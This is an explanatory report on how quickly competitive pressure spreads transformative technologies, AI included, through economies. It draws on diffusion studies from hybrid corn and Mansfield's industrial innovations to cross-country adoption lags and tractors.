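# How quickly competitive pressure spreads transformative technology through economies

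## What exactly is the claim, and what would count as rapid spread?

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new technology through the people, firms and countries that could use it. Economists have studied it since at least the 1950s, when Zvi Griliches examined the spread of hybrid corn across American farms. Edwin Mansfield did the same for major innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads. Diffusion matters because an invention that few people use adds little to anyone's income. *Adoption of New Technology* (Hall and Khan, 2003) argues that diffusion, rather than invention, ultimately determines the pace of economic growth. It quotes the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who in 1972 was struck by how slow diffusion seemed overall and how widely its speed varied from one invention to the next.

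Competition is one force that could speed up the spread of a new technology. A firm that cuts its costs with a new machine can undercut its rivals, who lose sales until they buy the machine too, or close. Forecasts about AI now rely heavily on this old argument. McKinsey, the consultancy, made peer pressure central to a forecast in Harvard Business Review as early as 2018. In more ambitious versions since then, once a few firms hand much of their work to AI, the rest must follow quickly or fail, and the whole economy changes within years.

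### Who makes the claim

Eric Crampton, an economist in New Zealand, gave a short and unusually clear version of the claim in a blog post of 27 February 2026, *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement*. ("Schumpeterian" refers to Joseph Schumpeter, who described capitalism as a process in which new firms keep destroying old ones.) Crampton was replying to *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), in which the trading firm Citadel Securities attacked a viral essay by Citrini about AI wiping out office jobs. According to Fortune (2026), Citadel's central charge was that Citrini had confused a recursive technology with recursive adoption. AI may help to build better AI, and that process may compound, but firms' use of AI need not compound in the same way. Reorganising a company costs money, regulators step in, and later uses of a technology bring smaller returns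 than the first ones.

Crampton agrees with all of that but questions whether it settles the matter. Even if old institutions are slow to change, the market should replace them if firms that "really get AI" are sufficiently more productive, because new firms have no old habits to unlearn. This argument doesn't require existing firms to change, which makes it stronger than the usual version, in which frightened managers copy their competitors. It also answers much of what Citadel wrote about the cost of organisational change. However, a startup still pays the same price for computing power as a bank does, and it needs the same licence in a licensed trade.

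Crampton hedges ("I dunno"), with some reason. He notes that very productive firms coexist with much less productive ones in the same industry, but that spread ought to be narrow if markets removed laggards promptly. His suggestion therefore depends heavily on what counts as "large enough", which he does not specify. His example is the writer Aella, who made charts quickly with Anthropic's model Claude that he rates above anything New Zealand's statistics agency has published. This may well show a gap in productivity, but it does not show displacement, because a government agency does not lose its budget when a blogger makes better charts.

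Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put forward both versions at different times. In November 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that a few people inside large companies and governments grasp what AI can do, but they are too few to move the organisation. When a rival adopts AI, they can use that to persuade their colleagues. Enthusiasts at a bank, for example, can say that some new hedge fund is about to take the bank's business. Amodei called the combination "the specter of competition plus a few visionaries". He expected it to work in five or ten years, rather than fifty or a hundred years or five or ten hours, and described this as "just an instinct".

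In January 2026, Amodei added startups to his argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he accepts that slow diffusion is real and that adoption will take years in some places, but argues that this will "merely buy us time". He says startups will make adoption easier for slow traditional companies or, failing that, may disrupt them directly. He predicts disruption to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A month later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he distinguished two fast curves, one for what the models can do and another, downstream of it, for how they spread through the economy. He expected the second to outpace every earlier technology but not to be "infinitely fast", because a large enterprise has to get a new tool past its lawyers, its security staff and several layers of management. He said startups adopt products like Anthropic's coding assistant many months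 before a big food distributor does.

Amodei sees many firms making decisions about AI, so his testimony is useful. But he also sells AI, and most of the firms he sees came to buy it.

### The claim in steps

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Early adopters gain a large advantage. Their costs fall or their products improve by enough to matter, even after they have paid for the change.
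2. Rivals see the advantage and can tell that the technology is the source of it.
3. Rivals then either copy the adopters (imitation) or lose their market to them (displacement).
4. Whichever of the two happens, it takes only a few years.
5. The same holds across most of the economy, and not just in software or finance.

The claim is harder to refute than it looks because technology can spread through either imitation or displacement. Even if established banks need ten years to reorganise, the claim can still hold if new banks can take their customers in three. A critic has to show that both routes are slow in the same industry. Visibility matters only for imitation, because a firm can go bankrupt without learning why its competitor was cheaper. The first and last steps of the claim have no such alternative. If the advantage is small, both routes are weak. And if the process works only where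 customers can switch easily and new firms can enter freely, it may transform advertising while leaving hospitals, schools and ministries much as they were.

Economic theory offers some support for the mechanism. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, states the general rule that when competitive firms adopt a technology that lowers costs, prices fall, and so do the profits of firms that have not adopted it. (He goes on to argue that AI may not follow this rule.) But falling profits alone do not give a firm reason to adopt this year. As Hall and Khan stress, a firm is usually choosing between adopting now and adopting later, rather than between adopting and never adopting. The costs come at the start and cannot be recovered, while the benefits arrive gradually and are uncertain. For the claim to hold, the profits a firm loses to competition by waiting must outweigh whatever it learns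 or saves by letting others go first.

Fast adoption would support the forecast without showing that competitive pressure was the cause, because a technology can spread quickly when it is cheap and useful, even if rivalry plays little part. Amodei himself attributes the recent growth of AI in companies largely to "the pure strength of the technology itself". The cause matters in practice because if firms adopt a technology because it is good, a sheltered monopoly may adopt it as fast as anyone.

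### The terms, in one factory

In a furniture factory in the 1890s, one steam engine drives every saw and lathe through shafts and belts. The owner buys an electric motor and uses it to run a single saw. This is *adoption*, a user's first productive use of a technology. *Diffusion* is the spread of the technology through the population of possible users, as other factories buy motors. *Intensity of use* is how much of a factory's work the motor does, which is close to zero when the owner first installs it.

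The electric motor is also a *general-purpose technology*. The term comes from *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, where Bresnahan and Trajtenberg require that many industries use the technology, that it has the potential to keep improving, and that its improvement makes research in those industries more productive. Motors qualified because they drove printing presses and looms as well as saws, they improved, and engineers redesigned machines and whole buildings around them.

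Plot the share of factories with a motor against time and the line will usually look like a stretched letter S, slow at first, then steep, then flat. This is the *S-curve*. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, a survey of the field, give the version that researchers most often fit to data, the logistic function:

$$L_t = \frac{\delta_1}{1 + e^{-(\delta_2 + \delta_3 t)}}$$

Here $L_t$ is the share of possible users who have adopted by time $t$. The parameter $\delta_1$ is the ceiling, which need not be 100%, $\delta_2$ shifts the curve earlier or later, and $\delta_3$ sets the speed. Growth is fastest when adoption reaches half the ceiling, at $t = -\delta_2/\delta_3$.

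The S-curve by itself doesn't support either side of the AI debate, though people sometimes treat it as if it does, because the same shape can take three years or sixty. The shape also doesn't show what caused it. Hall and Khan describe two standard ways to generate an S-curve, neither of which requires competition between firms. In the first, firms value the technology differently, and as its price falls it becomes worthwhile for a few of them, then for the large middle group, then for the stragglers. In the second, all firms would benefit equally, but each hears of the technology from a neighbour, so the news spreads like an infection.

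### Three measures that can sit decades apart

Suppose there are a hundred furniture factories of equal size. Ten years after the first motor, fifty factories own one, and each of those fifty makes a tenth of its furniture with it. Half of the firms use the technology, but only 5% of the industry's output comes from it. If motor-driven work yields 20% more per worker, productivity in the whole industry has risen by about 1%, before subtracting the time and money the changeover took. All three figures are correct, so the same spread could look dramatic when measured by the share of firms and disappointing when measured by productivity.

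The usual studies of diffusion record only whether a company has adopted a technology. Comin and Mestieri point out that these studies count a company as an adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. Total use is the share of users multiplied by the average amount each of them uses. Card payments per head, for instance, are the fraction of people who hold a card times the average number of payments per holder.

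The real history of the electric motor has the same gaps. Devine (1983) places the first use of electric motors in a factory about 45 years before 1929, so around 1884. In the American series that Atack and Bateman compiled in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, motors account for roughly 5% of manufacturing horsepower in 1899, 25% in 1909, 39% in 1914 and 55% in 1919. They passed half more than thirty years after the first factory installed one. Horsepower is only a proxy for output, but a much closer one than the number of factories with at least one motor.

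Productivity gains followed yet another timetable. Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General Purpose Technologies* (2005) compares electricity with information technology and dates the electric era in the United States from 1894 to 1930. It found that productivity growth tended to be lower in the two eras than at other times, with a slowdown at the start of each, so an observer in 1905 could have found many electric motors but no sign of the productivity gain.

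Surveys of AI already show a similar separation. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms were using AI. Yet the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. AI's spread therefore looks fast when measured by the share of firms using it, but slow when measured by executives' hours of use or by reported effects.

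Counting users can understate a technology's spread as well as exaggerate it. Crampton notes that statistics could show only a small proportion of workers relying heavily on AI, while the same figures weighted by market share looked quite different. If only ten of the hundred factories in the earlier example electrify, but do it thoroughly and take 60% of the market, a count of firms gives 10%. The share of output made with motors is at least 60%, provided the ten make everything that way. Counts overstate the spread when many firms adopt a little, and understate it when a few adopt fully and grow. Displacement would produce the second case, so a fair test of the claim needs figures weighted by output or sales wherever they exist.

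### What counts as rapid

This report measures spread by the time from first productive use to majority productive use, when more than half of the relevant output comes from the technology. Under five years is rapid, five to fifteen years is moderate, and several decades is slow. These bands are a convention, and other authors draw the lines elsewhere. Twenty years falls between moderate and slow, and in such cases the number is more informative than a label. The five-year limit matches what people tend to mean by "a few years" and is the upper end of Amodei's 2026 range for entry-level jobs, though the five to ten years he gave in 2024 would be moderate.

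The logistic curve shows how demanding the bands are. With a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of use to non-use grows by a constant factor each year. To go from 1% to 50% in five years, that ratio must grow by about 150% a year, compared with 36% for fifteen years and 17% for thirty. In American factories, the ratio of electric to other horsepower grew by about 17% a year between 1899 and 1919.

The choice of starting date also matters. Counting from an invention gives longer times than counting from its first productive use, and AI has no agreed starting date. Firms used machine learning long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If generative AI counts as a new technology dating from that release, the five-year band runs until late 2027, but if it is a continuation of earlier machine learning, the band has already ended.

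AI forecasters also need to distinguish a *capability takeoff*, a rapid rise in what AI systems can do, from an *impact takeoff*, a rapid rise in how much AI changes the economy, as Davidson (2023) does in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson notes that either can be faster than the other. Regulation and other bottlenecks may hold back the use of very capable systems for decades, or adoption delays may shrink as the systems improve, so that the impact arrives faster than the capabilities did.

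## How long have major technologies taken to spread across economies?

Over the past two centuries, countries began to use major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published that estimate in 2010, using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries. Their earlier working paper behind the estimate, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), gives an average of 47 years and a median of 35.

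These figures are *adoption lags*, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Long lags are only weak evidence against the expectation that competition spreads a technology in a few years, because how long an English invention takes to reach Nigeria is a poor guide to how two rival firms in Manchester behave.

### Dating an arrival from the shape of a curve

Comin and Hobijn estimate the year in which each of 166 countries first used each technology, since nobody recorded those years. They work backwards from figures on use, such as the tonnage of steamships or the kilowatt-hours of electricity a country produced.

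On a logarithmic scale, the figures climb steeply at first and then bend towards a straight line. In their survey of the field, Comin and Mestieri note that the curves for different countries look like copies of one another. Kenya's electricity curve resembles the American one, moved to the right and down. In simplified form, the common curve is

$$y_t = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - D) + \varepsilon_t$$

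Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of what a country produces with the technology in year $t$, $\tau$ is the year of invention and $\varepsilon_t$ is an error term. The curve's shape, set by $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$, is the same for every country. Countries differ only in the adoption lag $D$, which moves the curve sideways, and $\beta_1$, which moves it up or down. Comin and Mestieri use $\beta_1$ to measure intensity of use. The version they fit to data also adjusts for national income, since richer countries buy more of most things.

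The lag is estimated from the curve's bend, which shows how quickly growth in a technology's use slows. The logarithmic term adds $\beta_3/(t - \tau - D)$ to growth each year, which is $\beta_3/10$ ten years after arrival and only $\beta_3/50$ after fifty. The faster a country's growth is slowing, the more recently it must have started using the technology. The number of ships or telephones in the country doesn't affect the estimated date. Comin and Hobijn estimate the curve's shape from American data, which they trust most, and then find the lag that best fits each other country.

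The method is clever but fragile. Of 1,278 combinations of country and technology, only 836 gave usable estimates, and in almost a third of cases the estimated arrival date was more than ten years before the technology was invented. Some of the usable estimates are also hard to believe. The average lag for passenger railways is 101 years, and the paper's table of deviations gives Britain a lag five years longer than that. Passenger trains would then have reached Britain in about 1931, more than a century after the opening of the English railway that the paper uses to date the invention.

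$D$ is a country's average delay in taking up successive versions of a technology, so it can be above zero even where the technology began. This partly explains the estimate, but it can't account for a delay of a century in Britain, where the railway began. Averages over dozens of countries are more reliable than any single date.

### Steamships and computers

Comin and Hobijn date the steamship from an American patent of 1788. They estimate that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The Japanese date is doubtful, because Japanese companies ran steamships well before 1901 and the estimated curve is a bad fit for Japan, which lost almost its whole merchant fleet in the Second World War. Still, arrival dates differ widely between countries, and the average lag after the patent is 118 years.

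Counting from 1973, personal computers took an average of 14 years to reach a country. The tenth percentile is 10 years and the ninetieth is 17, so most countries got computers within a few years of one another. Singapore and Hong Kong both got them in about 1987.

Technologies rank differently by the vertical shift, which reflects how intensively countries use a technology once it arrives. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and compared each country's intensity of use with the average of 17 "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan. The average country used ships at about 75% of the Western intensity and computers at about 55%. Computers arrived nearly everywhere at once, but the gap in use between poor and rich countries was then wider than it had been for ships.

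A *usage lag* expresses such a gap in years. It is the time since the United States last had the level of use that another country has now. In 2002, Spain had about as many personal computers per head as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. Uruguay's electricity output per head in 1990 matched the American figure for 1949, a lag of 41 years.

### Lags for old and new technologies

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, added mobile networks, solar and wind power and electric vehicles to the technologies studied. It covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years, compared with 42 in Comin and Mestieri's 2017 paper. It also estimates that developing economies use technologies 53% as intensively as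 advanced ones. The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the three studies share most of their data and nearly all of their method.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag in years: Comin and Hobijn | Comin and Mestieri | Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-spinning machines | 1779 | – | 130 | 117 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 110 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 49 | 51 |
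| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 47 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 36 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | – | – | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | – | – | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | – | – | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | – | – | 2 |

The kind of technology matters more than the country. In Comin and Hobijn's data, differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in lags and differences between countries for 18%. (Another 11% belongs to both and the rest is unexplained.)

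Solar power and electric vehicles also show that recent inventions can spread slowly, though the measured lag depends on the starting date. The WIPO figures count electric vehicles from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Counting from around 1900, when electric cars were already on American roads, would add about seventy years to the lag, while counting from the first modern electric car that a family could buy would remove most of it.

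### Earlier arrival, wider gaps in use

Countries have adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Comin and Hobijn find that for each decade later that a technology was invented, the delay between its invention and its adoption was 4.3 years shorter. This trend is almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before computers or modern globalisation.

The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has shrunk faster outside the West. Comin and Mestieri estimate that for each year later a technology was invented, the lag was 0.76% shorter in Western countries and 1.06% shorter elsewhere. Their fitted lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a typical Western country and 79 years to reach a typical country elsewhere. For a technology invented in 2000, the implied lags are about 9 and 12 years.

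The lags for the most recent technologies are probably too short, because Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003 and include a country only if it has more than ten yearly observations of the technology. This excludes countries that went online after about 1993, so the measured lag for the internet could hardly exceed ten years. Its ninety-ninth percentile is 11. For mobile phones, the same rule limits the lag to about 20 years, and the ninety-ninth percentile is exactly 20. This limit can't explain the fall from 118 years for ships to 46 for cars, so the acceleration is real, but the single-digit figures at the bottom of the table are hard to rely on.

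Intensity of use, by contrast, has diverged. Outside the West, intensity relative to the Western level is 0.5% lower for each year later a technology was invented, so it is about 39% lower for a technology invented a century after another. Average Western income rose from 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in adoption lags account for much of the income divergence in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity account for the divergence in the twentieth.

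Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (2006) found that countries converged faster in their use of technologies developed since 1925 than in their use of older ones. This is compatible with Comin and Mestieri's result, because latecomers can catch up faster than they used to and still end up further behind. Convergence within one technology describes how fast latecomers close the gap as they climb the steep part of the curve, whereas Comin and Mestieri's intensity describes the gap that remains once every country's curve has straightened out.

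Fink and colleagues report that the gap in intensity has begun to close for technologies invented since 1990. They estimate that developing economies use 2G mobile networks at 110% of the advanced level, 3G at 98% and 4G at 135%. But those are the only three post-1990 technologies in the data. The figures also count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone, so they are closer to a measure of arrival than of use. For all three, and for electric vehicles, the average estimated arrival date is within a year of the start of the data, which suggests that the dates were affected by when the records begin.

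### Spread within one country

Competitive pressure acts mostly between firms that sell to the same customers, so a technology's spread within one economy is better evidence than its spread between continents. In *Time for a Change*, Grübler (1996) measured spread within the United States as the time a technology took to go from 10% to 90% of its final extent. On a logistic curve, going from 1% to 50% takes only 5% longer, so his figures can be sorted directly into the bands for rapid, moderate and slow spread.

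Few major technologies have spread rapidly. Canals took 31 years, railways 55 and surfaced roads 64. The average was 57.5 years in a sample of 117 changes and 41 years in a larger sample of 265, where the largest group took between 15 and 30 years. The samples also include social changes, such as the spread of literacy, and a few of the processes took only a few years.

Cars replaced horses on American roads in 12 years by this measure. Grübler attributes the speed to normal replacement rather than rivalry. A working horse lasted about ten to twelve years, as did a car, and people switched when the old one wore out. Catalytic converters also took 12 years to spread through the American car fleet, for the same reason. Where the old equipment lasts for decades, as with power stations and housing, he expects change to take several decades or even a century, and to be costly to speed up.

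Steel offers a rough test of how much competition can explain the speed of adoption. American steelmakers replaced the old crucible process in less than two decades, yet electric-arc furnaces took nearly seven decades to spread through the same industry. Competition among steelmakers surely changed over that time, but it is hard to believe that it changed enough to cause this difference on its own.

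Grübler also found that countries that adopted cars later ended up using them less. The United States began adopting cars widely around 1910 and had almost 600 per thousand people when he wrote. Britain started around 1930 and had about 400, and Japan started in the 1950s and had about 300. Latecomers adopted cars faster because they could learn from the pioneers, but they had less time to build suburbs and habits around them.

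He is less sure than Comin and Hobijn that technologies are spreading faster. He suggests that individual technologies may spread no faster than they once did, and that life seems to change faster because many more of them are spreading at once. Comin and Mestieri cite some evidence against this in their survey. Cox and Alm (1996) found that the time for a quarter of potential users in the United States to adopt a technology fell over the twentieth century, though most of their cases were household goods. There is good evidence that lags between countries have shortened, but much weaker evidence that technologies now spread faster among firms within a country.

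The most recent evidence on a single economy comes from *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025), which searched patents, job advertisements and companies' earnings calls for phrases associated with new technologies. Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor produced 56% of the technologies with the greatest economic impact. As each technology matured, employers elsewhere in the United States began to hire for it, but hiring took around 50 years to spread fully across the country. Less skilled jobs spread first, while highly skilled jobs remained concentrated for decades in the places that pioneered the technology.

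Fifty years is strikingly long for a country with one currency, one language of business and no internal tariffs, but it does not measure how long firms took to start using the technologies. According to VoxEU's *How disruptive technologies diffuse*, an account of an earlier version of the research, the job advertisements covered people who produce or develop a technology as well as those who use it. A bank in Ohio can run Californian software the day it is released without hiring a programmer. Full dispersal is also a far stricter test than majority use.

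### How much of the lag could competition affect?

Much of a 45-year lag passes before any company can use the technology to compete. Grübler cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations, which typically took 15 to 40 years to go from invention to first practical application. Enrico Fermi's team ran a nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, but the first American commercial plant in Grübler's account opened in 1958. Between those years, no electricity company could have lost customers to a nuclear-powered rival. Similarly, the lag for mobile phones starts with a single call in 1973, years before anyone could buy a mobile phone.

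The average also gives a poor country with no reliable electricity the same weight as the United States. Comin and Hobijn estimate much shorter lags than the average for the United States, at about 20 years for electricity, 8 for personal computers and 5 for the internet. A forecast about American or German firms should start from these shorter lags, if it uses adoption lags at all.

A long adoption lag can hide rapid spread after a technology arrives. For example, a technology might reach one country after forty years and be adopted by every firm there within three. In another country, it might arrive after two years but take forty more to reach half of output. The first country has a much longer adoption lag, although competition may have spread the technology quickly once it arrived. Distinguishing such cases requires studies that follow firms within an industry.

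All these averages also leave out technologies that failed. Comin and Mestieri chose 25 technologies from a data set of 104 because those had broad data for rich and poor countries and records of their early years. That suits their purpose, but someone looking at a new technology doesn't yet know whether it belongs on such a list. Nineteenth-century American inventors registered more than a thousand patents for devices to stop steam locomotives from throwing out sparks, which set fire to forests and houses. None solved the problem, so a railway that rushed to match its rival's spark arrester would have wasted its money. The problem ended only when diesel and electric engines replaced steam.

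### The race to 50 million users

Popular charts give a far more dramatic picture. They rank technologies by the years each took to reach 50 million users, typically showing decades for the telephone, a few years for the internet and a small fraction of a year for ChatGPT.

The time a technology takes to reach 50 million users is a misleading measure of its speed because it also depends on the size of the market. Fifty million was close to half the population of the United States in the 1920s, and it is well under 1% of the world's population now. Two technologies could each take 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their markets, one with 100 million people and the other with 8 billion. Counting from the day each has reached one person in a thousand, the first would take about 47 years to reach 50 million users and the second 12 or 13. A chart of these times would show a fourfold acceleration,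 even though both technologies spread at the same speed.

The starting dates don't match either. A chart that counts ChatGPT from its release and the telephone from its invention compares a finished product with a prototype. ChatGPT also reached people through phones and internet connections that had taken decades to spread, while early telephone companies had to string the wires themselves. Like the academic samples, such charts include only technologies that succeeded.

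ChatGPT's early growth was still remarkable. Fink and colleagues report that the United States supplied more than 70% of the world's generative AI traffic at launch and only about 25% a month later, so the delay between countries was only weeks. By mid-2023, ChatGPT had roughly 500 million unique users a month, which they equate to 12.5% of the global workforce. The objection about population doesn't apply to this figure because it is a share, and nothing in the historical tables comes close to it.

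The figure is still a count of people who used the service at least once in a month, which could mean asking a single question. Someone who opens a free website also doesn't have to replace machines or persuade a board, and usually has no rival to worry about. The speed at which hundreds of millions of people did so is therefore poor evidence of how fast a bank or a steelworks would follow its competitors.

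## How quickly have firms followed the first adopter in their industry?

Firms have usually taken most of a decade to follow the first adopter in their industry, and sometimes two or three decades. In the best-known study, Edwin Mansfield examined twelve innovations in American industry and found that it took 7.8 years on average for half of the large firms to adopt them. These times are much shorter than the adoption lags between countries, partly because they are measured from when a firm in the industry first has the technology working.

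### Measuring speed with one number

Most of these studies fit the logistic curve, usually written in the form

$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the share of firms, output or farmland that uses the technology in year $t$, $K$ is the ceiling, $a$ places the curve in time and $b$ is the speed. Rearranging the formula turns the curve into a straight line, which is easy to fit to data:

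$$\ln\frac{P}{K - P} = a + bt$$

The left-hand side is about −2.2 when use is at 10% of the ceiling and about +2.2 when it is at 90%, so going from 10% to 90% takes about $4.4/b$ years. That is nearly 15 years if $b$ is 0.3 and about 7 if $b$ is 0.6. This 10–90 time leaves out the years before a technology reaches 10%, which can be many.

### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn seed, made by crossing inbred lines, yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary seed. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids in each of 31 American states and in 132 districts within them. This reduced the yearly figures for each area to three numbers, and Griliches then looked for the causes of each number. The 10–90 times in this table follow from his estimates of $b$.

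| State | Year it reached 10% of its ceiling | $b$ | Years from 10% to 90% | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4 | 100% |
| Illinois | 1936 | 0.79 | 6 | 100% |
| New York | 1939 | 0.36 | 12 | 95% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 13 | 80% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 10 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 9 | 80% |

Georgia started planting hybrid corn twelve years after Iowa, but its farmers could have done little about the delay. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each area, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to places that grew a lot of corn, where selling was cheap. Their salesmen called on every farm in the Corn Belt, but doing the same among the South's small, scattered farms would have been far too expensive. Griliches therefore attributes the start dates mainly to suppliers and the speed of the spread mainly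 to farmers.

In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) argues that profit explains much of the difference in how quickly farmers adopted hybrid corn. Hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, so they added more bushels per acre where yields were already high, and farms with more acres of corn gained more in total. Farmers have a stronger reason to switch when the gain is large, and they notice it sooner. Sociologists had stressed farmers' education, personality and social position. Griliches found that living standards did not help to explain the differences between states, but he concedes that poor corn and poverty occurred together so often that their effects are hard to separate.

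Iowa passed the halfway mark in adopting hybrids around the end of 1937. That was about five years after experiment stations began supplying them in commercial quantities in 1933, which makes it a borderline case of rapid spread. It was nearly fourteen years after 1924, when Iowa farmers could first buy seed from a hybrid cross.

Rivalry probably had little to do with how fast hybrid corn spread. A corn farmer sells into a market far too large for one neighbour to affect, so a farmer who kept the old seed lost no customers when the farm next door switched. If enough farms switched, the extra corn could push the price down, but for everyone, including those who had switched. Hybrid corn spread fast because it was profitable and because a farmer could try it on part of a field without buying a machine.

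### Twelve innovations in four industries

Firms took longer to adopt machinery. Mansfield's 1961 paper, *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, covers twelve innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railroads. All but one required heavy new equipment. He counted only the larger firms in each industry and recorded when each began using the innovation.

In *Technology Diffusion*, a review of the results, the economist Nancy Stokey (2021) reports that the time until half of the firms had adopted ranged from 0.9 to 15 years, and that many of the innovations took 20 years or more to reach them all. *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry* (Mansfield, 1965) gives some of the longer times. The major American railroads took about 15 years to adopt diesel locomotives, 25 to adopt centralised traffic control and 30 to adopt car retarders, which brake freight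 cars in sorting yards.

The twelve innovations took an average of 7.8 years to reach half of the firms, which is moderate rather than rapid. Even this average makes spread look faster than it typically is, because all twelve innovations eventually reached every large firm, so the sample contains no failures, and because a firm counted as an adopter from its first machine.

Mansfield then tried to explain why $b$ differed between innovations. He measured profitability as the payback period that firms normally required, divided by the payback period of the innovation. If firms wanted their money back within four years and the new machine returned it in two, profitability was 2. Raising profitability by 1 raised $b$ by about 0.53. With that increase, an innovation whose $b$ had been 0.3 would spread from 10% to 90% of firms in about five years instead of fifteen. A larger initial outlay relative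 to the firms' assets slowed the spread.

These two factors and a constant for each industry fit the data almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997. But the fit required estimating six coefficients from twelve cases, and the estimates are somewhat sensitive to one outlier, the tin can. Mansfield also tested the durability of the old equipment, the growth of the industry, the business cycle and a trend over time, and none had a statistically significant effect. The lack of a significant trend is consistent with Grübler's doubt that individual technologies spread faster than they used to, though twelve cases could easily be too few to detect one.

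Mansfield's equation has a separate constant for each industry. Under this equation, an innovation with the same profitability and relative outlay can take 14 years less to spread from 10% to 90% of firms in brewing than on the railroads. Mansfield suggests that the railroads were slower because their managers were conservative, their companies were short of money and their workers resisted change. Brewers may also have competed harder, but a comparison of four industries can't separate these explanations.

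Mansfield found only a weak tendency for the same firms to adopt early each time, although larger firms and those with more to gain from a particular innovation started sooner. This complicates the idea that markets will replace laggards with better firms, because a company that is late to adopt one machine may survive by adopting another early.

### What "imitation" does and doesn't show

Mansfield's model has an imitation effect built into it. With a ceiling of 100%, its simplest version is

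$$\frac{dP}{dt} = bP(1 - P)$$

The term $(1 - P)$ is the share of firms that have yet to adopt, and $bP$ is the rate at which they do so. If twice as many firms have the machine, the remaining firms adopt at twice the rate. This may reflect competitive pressure, since a firm without the machine presumably suffers more as more of its rivals get one. The equation fits the data well, which is consistent with competitive pressure but doesn't prove it.

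That inference is wrong because both explanations of the S-curve that Hall and Khan describe can produce the same equation without rivalry. For example, adoption can follow that equation when users pass on news of a technology, even among organisations that don't compete, such as hospitals in different cities.

Falling costs can do it too, without any contact between firms. Suppose that the machine is worth more to some firms than to others, and that the logarithm of its value follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution with centre $\mu$ and spread $s$. The logarithm of its cost starts at $c$ and falls by $g$ a year. If each firm buys as soon as the machine is worth more than it costs, the share of firms that have bought one is

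$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mu - c + gt)/s}}$$

This is the logistic curve again, with $b = g/s$. If costs fall by about 14% a year ($g = 0.15$) and $s$ is 0.5, then $b$ is 0.3 and adoption takes nearly 15 years to rise from 10% to 90%. An economist who fitted Mansfield's equation to these firms would find a strong imitation effect, even though rivals had no effect on when any of them bought the machine.

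Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, adds that the speed of adoption may depend on how fast suppliers can expand, and that use of a technology leads to improvements that attract more users. To detect competitive pressure, a study has to show that a firm responds to its rivals' adoption when costs and information stay the same.

Competition can even slow the spread of a new technology. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, recounts Nathan Rosenberg's argument that an old technology often improves sharply once a new one threatens it. The usual example is the sailing ship, whose productivity rose rapidly in the nineteenth century while steamships were spreading, which gave shipowners less reason to buy steamers.

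### Tractors

American agriculture in the early twentieth century was close to the textbook picture of competition, with many small producers selling much the same goods, yet tractors took decades to replace horses. Manufacturers introduced tractors around 1910, but few farms had one before 1920, and adoption sped up only after 1940. Farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960.

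Economists long found the slow adoption of tractors puzzling, because a tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s. One study of the Corn Belt estimated that for every farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one.

Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that farmers were not too slow to switch from horses to tractors. The price of a tractor changed little after 1920, but their index of its quality more than doubled by 1955, so the same money bought a much better tractor. Horses also need a lot of human labour, which was cheap for a long time. Real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, fell by half in the next four years, and doubled between 1940 and 1950.

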